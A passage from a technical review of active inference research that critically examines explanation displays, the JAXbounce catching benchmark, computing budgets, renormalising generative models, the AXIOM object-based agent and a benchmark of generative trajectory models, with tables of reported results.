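The displays explain less than claimed. They show what the agent believes, but not which measurements led a neural network to that belief. The three levels of demand are readable because the designers defined them, whereas a latent state learned from raw data has no such labels. The researchers call the explanations causal, but they don't report changing a belief while keeping the measurements fixed to see whether the action changes as the display implies. They also don't report whether operators understood the displays or used them to catch mistakes.

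The description is also inconsistent. The heat maps mark moments when the agent performed a "Check" to gather information, but the listed actions include only capacity shares and serving rules. One formula adds the information gain to a score that the agent minimises, which would make it avoid information, while the published algorithm subtracts it. Champion and colleagues' experiments showed that this sign can determine how an agent behaves, so an operator needs to know which version produced the chart.

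### A game for testing active inference

Each group so far has measured success differently, by balls in the right place, goals reached without collisions, energy saved or service targets met. A common benchmark would let researchers compare agents directly. Two attempts at this date from October 2026. One is *Benchmarking Generative Trajectory Models for Active-Inference Control* (2026), and the other is a Pong-style game that Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026) designed for active inference and present in *JAXbounce*.

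JAXbounce is a game meant to test how well an agent copes as its senses get worse. A ball falls, and the agent moves a bat sideways to catch it. The ball falls either straight down at a known or unknown speed, or diagonally at an unknown speed. The agent observes either four numbers or a greyscale image, and the researchers can add eight levels or types of noise.

The first agents have a lot of help. They are given the rules for how the ball and bat move, so they don't have to learn a transition model. The agent that takes images as input uses an encoder pretrained on 30,000 labeled images. In the main experiments, the score includes only the preference for a catch and leaves out information gain.

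With four numbers as input, agents caught more balls when they considered more plans or looked further ahead. Under heavy noise, they did better than a simple rule that calculates where the ball will land. The agent that saw images of 32 by 32 pixels was less robust. These are its catch rates in percent:

| | Clean image | Moderate random noise | 5% of pixels turned black or white |
|---|---|---|---|
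| Straight, known speed | 90 | 61 | 39 |
| Straight, unknown speed | 90 | 53 | 27 |
| Diagonal, unknown speed | 67 | 40 | 12 |

The encoder had trained only on much weaker noise, so the drop mainly shows how badly a network handles images unlike its training data, and is weaker evidence about planning.

In a separate test, Kaul and colleagues added unknown friction and switched on the information gain. The agent's friction estimate moved from 0.25 towards the true value of 0.35. They show no comparison run without the information gain, and an agent that moves the bat to catch the ball will learn something about friction anyway.

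For each decision, the agent compares 300 random plans of 100 steps each, so it makes 30,000 predictions per decision and 4.5 million in a trial of 150 decisions. A trial represents two and a half seconds of play. The tests with images ran for three days on four graphics cards.

### Equal data, unequal computing

The counts below are for one decision. "Plans scored" includes every round of refinement. PETS is the reinforcement learning planner that Nuijten and de Vries compared with their agent.

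| Agent | Plans scored | Predictions per plan | Samples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujii and Murata | 64 | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| Yokozawa and colleagues | 8 | 64 | 25 | 12,800 |
| Nuijten and de Vries | 20 | 40 | 16 | 12,800 |
| Kaul and colleagues | 300 | 100 | 1 | 30,000 |
| PETS | 2,000 | 25 | 20 | 1,000,000 |

The totals don't rank the agents by speed, because a prediction that includes an image takes far longer to compute than one with a few numbers. Nuijten and de Vries's agent also has to backpropagate through its predictions, and it makes another 10,240 predictions to choose between its final two plans.

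They gave all methods the same number of steps in the environment, but not the same amount of computing. PETS makes far more predictions per decision, while their own agent retrains every 100 steps instead of once per episode. When they halved its planning updates, an episode took only about 28% less time, so a large share of the computing must go to something other than those updates. A comparison with equal computing might turn out differently, particularly for a robot with a small onboard computer.

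World models outside active inference already cover a much wider range of tasks. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) surveys many besides Dreamer. MuZero, which learns to model only what it needs for planning, achieved superhuman results in several domains without being told the rules. Meta's V-JEPA 2, Google DeepMind's Genie and Nvidia's Cosmos learn from very large datasets and are then used for robot planning or for generating interactive environments. Each active inference system above learned from scratch for one table, one room, one production line or one radio cell.

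Some active inference researchers have begun to use the standard tests of reinforcement learning. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) includes eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots. The tasks include making a humanoid run and controlling a dog that has more joints to control than any other robot in the collection. The paper measures the final reward and the area under the learning curve, which also reflects how quickly the agent learns.

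Active inference lacks common tests, and Zidan and colleagues list fragmented evaluation as a problem for world models in general. The gap matters more for active inference because its supporters say it explores better. The robot, factory and 5G studies compared their agents with hand-written rules, networks that output actions directly, or altered versions of the same agents. None ran Dreamer on the same task with the same data and computing time.

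## Would another kind of generative model scale better?

An encoder and a transition network start with random weights, so the agent has to learn even that objects persist and move smoothly from data. Some active inference researchers have tried other models. Renormalising generative models use probability tables again but stack them in layers, and AXIOM represents a scene as a set of objects. Generative trajectory models still use neural networks but learn whole sequences of actions and observations.

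### Stacking tables over space and time

Table-based agents run into trouble because a single table has to cover every combination of causes. Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024), in *From pixels to planning*, avoid this with many small tables at different scales. The name "renormalising" comes from physics, where it refers to describing a system more coarsely while keeping the properties that matter. The program builds the model from the bottom up:

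1. It divides the image into small patches and reduces each patch to a few numbers, rounded to a few levels.
2. It groups neighbouring patches. Each distinct pattern that a group shows in the training data becomes a numbered state. Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference*, give the example of two binary variables that go through (0,0), (0,1), (0,1) and (1,1). Their states are 1, 2, 2 and 3.
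3. It records which state followed which. If a state has had several successors, each gets its own transition table, called a path.
4. It passes each group's state and path up as the observations of the next level, typically once every two time steps, and repeats the process until one group covers the whole image.

A state at the top therefore stands for a short event involving the whole image. It predicts the starting state and path of each group below it, and those groups do the same for the groups below them. Each group has only one parent, which keeps the tables small.

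Friston and colleagues tried this on a simple version of Pong. The screen is a grid of 12 by 9 cells, and each cell shows the background, the ball or one of three parts of the paddle. That allows 5^108, or about 10^75, configurations, but the model needs states only for patterns that have occurred in its training data. The program kept 1,024 of 21,280 frames of random play, all from sequences that led from one hit to the next without a miss. Building the model took about 18 seconds on a personal computer.

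The finished model had 233 events at the top level, each four frames long. To play, the agent works backwards from the events that contain a hit and rules out those that can't lead to one. It then moves the paddle so that its prediction of the next event comes true. In the demonstration it never missed the ball, even though the researchers added some randomness to its movements.

Much of this result comes from how the data were selected. The model contains only successful play, so it can hardly predict anything else. The 1,024 frames make up 256 events, of which 233 were distinct, so the model is close to a recording of its training data. That is enough when the ball always bounces the same way. In a version of Breakout where the ball started from random positions, the agent sometimes missed, though it recovered.

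Friston and colleagues concede that such models are "necessarily brittle", because they don't recognise events they haven't encountered. They declined to benchmark the method because, they said, active inference aims to maximise model evidence, but they consider the method's data efficiency self-evident. Their only standard dataset was MNIST. The program built its structure from 13 examples of each digit, then went through 10,000 images once and learned from about a fifth of them. It classified 95.1% of the test images correctly. Convolutional networks passed 99% in the 1990s, though with 60,000 training images. Accuracy was 99.8% on the half of the test images to which the model assigned the highest probability, so a low probability is a useful warning that a classification may be wrong.

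Until recently, few people could check how the method worked, because much of it existed only as MATLAB code. Zaghw and colleagues derived the equations step by step and translated the code into Python. They tested the translation on a simulated drone and a Pong-like game, where most numbers had to agree with the original to within one part in ten million, and all the tests passed. Python's own grouping routine matched the original for only 51 of 58 groups in the game, but the agent's behaviour stayed the same.

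They also found that the program doesn't follow the published equations exactly. The equations average the logarithms of uncertain probabilities, while the program takes the logarithm of the average. If the agent has a count of one for each of two outcomes, the equations give −1 and the program gives ln 0.5, or −0.693. With counts of 100 each, the results are −0.696 and −0.693. The program therefore adjusts less for scarce data. It also takes a shortcut when building the hierarchy, because it doesn't compare alternative structures by their expected free energy as the theory describes. Zaghw and colleagues stress that their translation confirms what the code does, not that the method is good. They leave comparisons with other methods to future work.

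### Describing a scene as objects

*AXIOM* (2025), by Conor Heins and colleagues, describes an agent of the same name that learns simple video games from images without neural networks. Several of AXIOM's developers worked at VERSES AI, a company built on active inference, which announced in June 2026 that it was ending its AI operations. That business decision is not evidence for or against the method.

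AXIOM combines four mixture models. A mixture model treats each data point as coming from one of several clusters. Each of the four has assumptions about objects built in:

| Model | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Slots | Assigns every pixel to an object | An object is a patch of roughly one colour, with a position, width and height |
| Identities | Sorts objects into types | Objects with similar colours and shapes behave alike |
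| Motions | Keeps a shared library of movements, such as falling or bouncing | Each movement follows a linear rule until the object switches to another |
| Interactions | Predicts the reward and each object's next movement | Of the other objects, only the nearest one within a certain distance matters |

Ten numbers describe each object, including its velocity and how long it has been out of sight. An image has 210 × 160 = 33,600 pixels, but a scene with eight objects needs only 80 numbers.

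The mixture models grow as data arrive. For a new data point y, the program finds the existing cluster that explains it best and compares that cluster's average log-density with a threshold:

ln p₀(y) + ln α

Here p₀ is the density under an empty cluster, and α sets how readily the model adds clusters. If p₀ is 0.01 and α is 0.1, the threshold is −6.9. A point that scores −4 joins the existing cluster, while one that scores −9 starts a new one.

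This rule should also help with the small objects that autoencoders tend to lose. AXIOM finds the worst-explained pixel and gives it a new slot if it falls below the threshold, however small the object is.

If the agent only added clusters, it would end up with a long list of single events. Every 500 frames, the program tries to merge pairs of interaction clusters, and it keeps a merger if the predictions of rewards and movements don't get worse. For example, the agent may have lost points each time the ball hit the bottom of the screen, at several different points. Merging those clusters lets it predict a penalty anywhere along the bottom.

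AXIOM learns from one frame at a time, without backpropagation or a store of past experience. It plans by simulating between 64 and 512 action sequences and scoring each on its expected reward plus the information it would gain about the interaction clusters. The printed formula has the sign of the information gain reversed, but the reported behaviour suggests that the program favours sequences that gain more information.

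The researchers built ten games for the test, each with simple single-coloured shapes, and gave every agent 10,000 steps. They compared AXIOM with DreamerV3 and with BBF, a reinforcement learning method that needs unusually little data for one without a world model. The table shows the total reward over all 10,000 steps, averaged over ten seeds:

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
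|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

The full agent beat both baselines on six games, tied with the better baseline on two, and came last on Cross and Drive. But the researchers write that it did at least as well as the baselines in every game.

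The version without information gain scored higher than the full agent on eight games and beat both baselines on nine. Some of these differences are smaller than the variation between seeds, but the one on Drive is not. The measure also counts the reward lost while exploring, which puts the full agent at a disadvantage. Still, AXIOM's lead over the baselines doesn't depend on seeking information, so it must come mostly from its model of objects. Merging mattered far more on some games. Without it, the score fell from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt.

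AXIOM had between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It took 270 to 552 milliseconds per step to learn and plan, while DreamerV3 took about 1,044 and BBF, which doesn't plan, took 135.

These results show that AXIOM learns quickly when its assumptions hold. The researchers designed the games themselves, using the single-coloured shapes that AXIOM's slots describe. The baselines had seemed no better than random on some games, but the researchers confirmed that more training improves them there. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which agent would be best after a million steps.

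A further test on Explode shows how much the agent's performance depends on the assumptions. Halfway through, the researchers changed either the shapes or the colours of the objects. New shapes didn't hurt performance, but new colours made the agent treat familiar objects as new types and relearn how they move, so its performance dipped before recovering. The researchers could prevent this by telling the agent to identify objects by shape alone, but they had to know in advance which feature would change.

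### Learning whole trajectories

A generative trajectory model learns a distribution over a whole stretch of future actions and observations. If the agent supplies a goal, the model can fill in both the actions and their results. If the agent supplies the actions, the model predicts only the observations. In *Benchmarking Generative Trajectory Models for Active-Inference Control*, Yulin Li, Mohsen Jafari and Andrea Matta ask whether one trained network can do everything that an active inference agent needs from its model. They set three requirements:

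- **Usable action proposals.** An agent can score only a limited number of plans, and even a perfect score is no help if none of them is any good.
- **Correct predictions under imposed actions.** The agent has to predict the results of any plan it considers, including plans that the model would not have proposed.
- **Evidence that tells hidden conditions apart.** The agent needs to know how strongly an observation supports each possible cause, which depends on the spread of the predictions as well as their average.

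The spread of the predictions affects how confident an agent should be. Suppose a ball stops 5 mm from the model's prediction for a level board and 15 mm from its prediction for a tilted one. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 10 mm, an agent that initially considered both equally likely should be 73% confident that the board is level. If the standard deviation is 2 mm, the agent should be practically certain.

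In the simulated test task, a flat pusher has to move a ball uphill, round an obstacle and into a goal area. The board tilts sideways by −15, 0 or 15 degrees, and the obstacle has three possible positions. The training data came from 216 successful demonstrations. Because demonstrations mostly show good actions, the researchers also returned the simulator to recorded moments and tried other actions, which gave them 65,195 short experiments.

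They compared four kinds of network. The first is a diffusion model. The second uses flow matching, which learns a smooth flow from noise to trajectories. The third is an autoregressive Transformer, which generates a trajectory piece by piece, each depending on the earlier ones. The fourth is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which is related to the models in earlier agents, but its latent variables describe a whole trajectory in a given situation.

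| | Diffusion | CVAE | Flow matching | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals: successful episodes out of 90 | 81 | 49 | 43 | 2 |
| Prediction: position error after six steps, in mm | 7.1 | 8.7 | 14.4 | 44.9 |
| Evidence: tilts identified correctly, in percent | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 79.3 |
| Evidence: log loss, in nats | 0.540 | 0.434 | 0.474 | 0.959 |
| Time per action, in milliseconds | 57.1 | 5.6 | 199.6 | 48.7 |

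In the first row, the agent knew the tilt and took the first action of one proposed plan before getting another. The log loss is the average surprise at the true tilt, and guessing would give 1.099.

The researchers set no thresholds for the three requirements, but diffusion did well on all of them. The CVAE met the second and third in a tenth of the computing time, but its proposals often failed. Flow matching was strong only on the third, and the Transformer fell short on all three. Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee good proposals. Giving the diffusion model the wrong tilt lowered its success rate by 80 percentage points, so the proposals also depend on correct beliefs.

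The log losses are oddly high for models that are right 99% of the time. Their confidence was on average within about six percentage points of their accuracy, so their correct answers can account for only about 0.1 nats of the loss. The rest must come from the eight or nine wrong answers out of 864, which the models must have given with extreme confidence. In an agent that updates its belief at every step, one such mistake could outweigh many correct observations.

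A second experiment tested how the models' beliefs changed over time by replaying 12 recorded trials in which the tilt changed from 0 to 15 degrees after ten actions. The models received no signal of the change. The diffusion model took a median of three observations to become 90% confident of the new tilt, and the others took four or five. But by observation 30, the diffusion model was right in 5 of the 12 trials, the Transformer in 7, and the other two in none. The recorded actions still suited a level board, so the ball had slipped away from the pusher, and the models had seen little of that kind of motion. After extra training on demonstrations of recovery from a change of tilt, the diffusion model needed one observation and was still right at the end of all 12 trials. No other model received this training, so the CVAE might have improved as much.

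This experiment tested the models only as passive observers. Nobody has yet used their beliefs to guide actions, or tested whether seeking information helps. The benchmark also doesn't include a recurrent state-space model, the usual design in deep agents, so we can't use it to tell whether learning whole trajectories works better than learning one transition at a time.

The evidence that learned proposals save computation is firmer. In a separate test, the simulator predicted the results of each plan, so the methods differed only in how they proposed plans. With about 44 milliseconds of planning per decision, planning with proposals from a CVAE succeeded in 16 of 18 trials, and in all 18 when the start and goal positions were new. The cross-entropy method failed every time, though it closed much of the gap when it had far more time to search.

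### What built-in structure gains and loses

The first argument for structured models is that they can learn from less data. AXIOM had only 10,000 steps to learn from, but it immediately applies what it learns about one ball to every similar ball. The researchers compare its assumptions to the basic expectations about objects that help people learn new tasks quickly. Friston and colleagues claim more broadly that hierarchical models are efficient because the world has similar structure at different scales.

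Structure also makes a model's beliefs easier to interpret. In the game Impact, the researchers plotted the clusters that AXIOM associates with losing points and found one at the bottom of the screen, where the player misses the ball. With a latent state learned by an autoencoder, they would first have had to train a probe or decoder to find out what its numbers mean.

These models are less general, to a degree that depends on what the designers build in. A renormalising model assumes mainly that neighbouring things vary together, so it can represent textures and backgrounds as well as objects. But its top level stores whole situations. If a ball can be in 100 places and a paddle in 10, training has to cover 1,000 combinations, whereas a model with separate objects has to represent only 110 positions. AXIOM has this advantage because it assumes that the world consists of objects. That assumption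 suits smoke and water less well because they have no fixed outline, and a patterned wall might need a slot for every patch of colour. The researchers acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions by hand, and they leave Atari games and Minecraft to future work.

Trajectory models require fewer assumptions about what a scene contains, but they need data that may be hard to get. A real robot can't return the world to an earlier moment 65,195 times to see what another action would have done. The researchers also built some structure into the benchmark's models by specifying that the hidden condition was the tilt and listing its three possible values.

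A fairer test of AXIOM would change its own games to break one assumption at a time, for example by adding patterned objects or forces that act at a distance. Running DreamerV3 alongside it for up to a million steps would show how much data a neural network needs to match AXIOM, and how quickly AXIOM loses its advantage when its assumptions are wrong.
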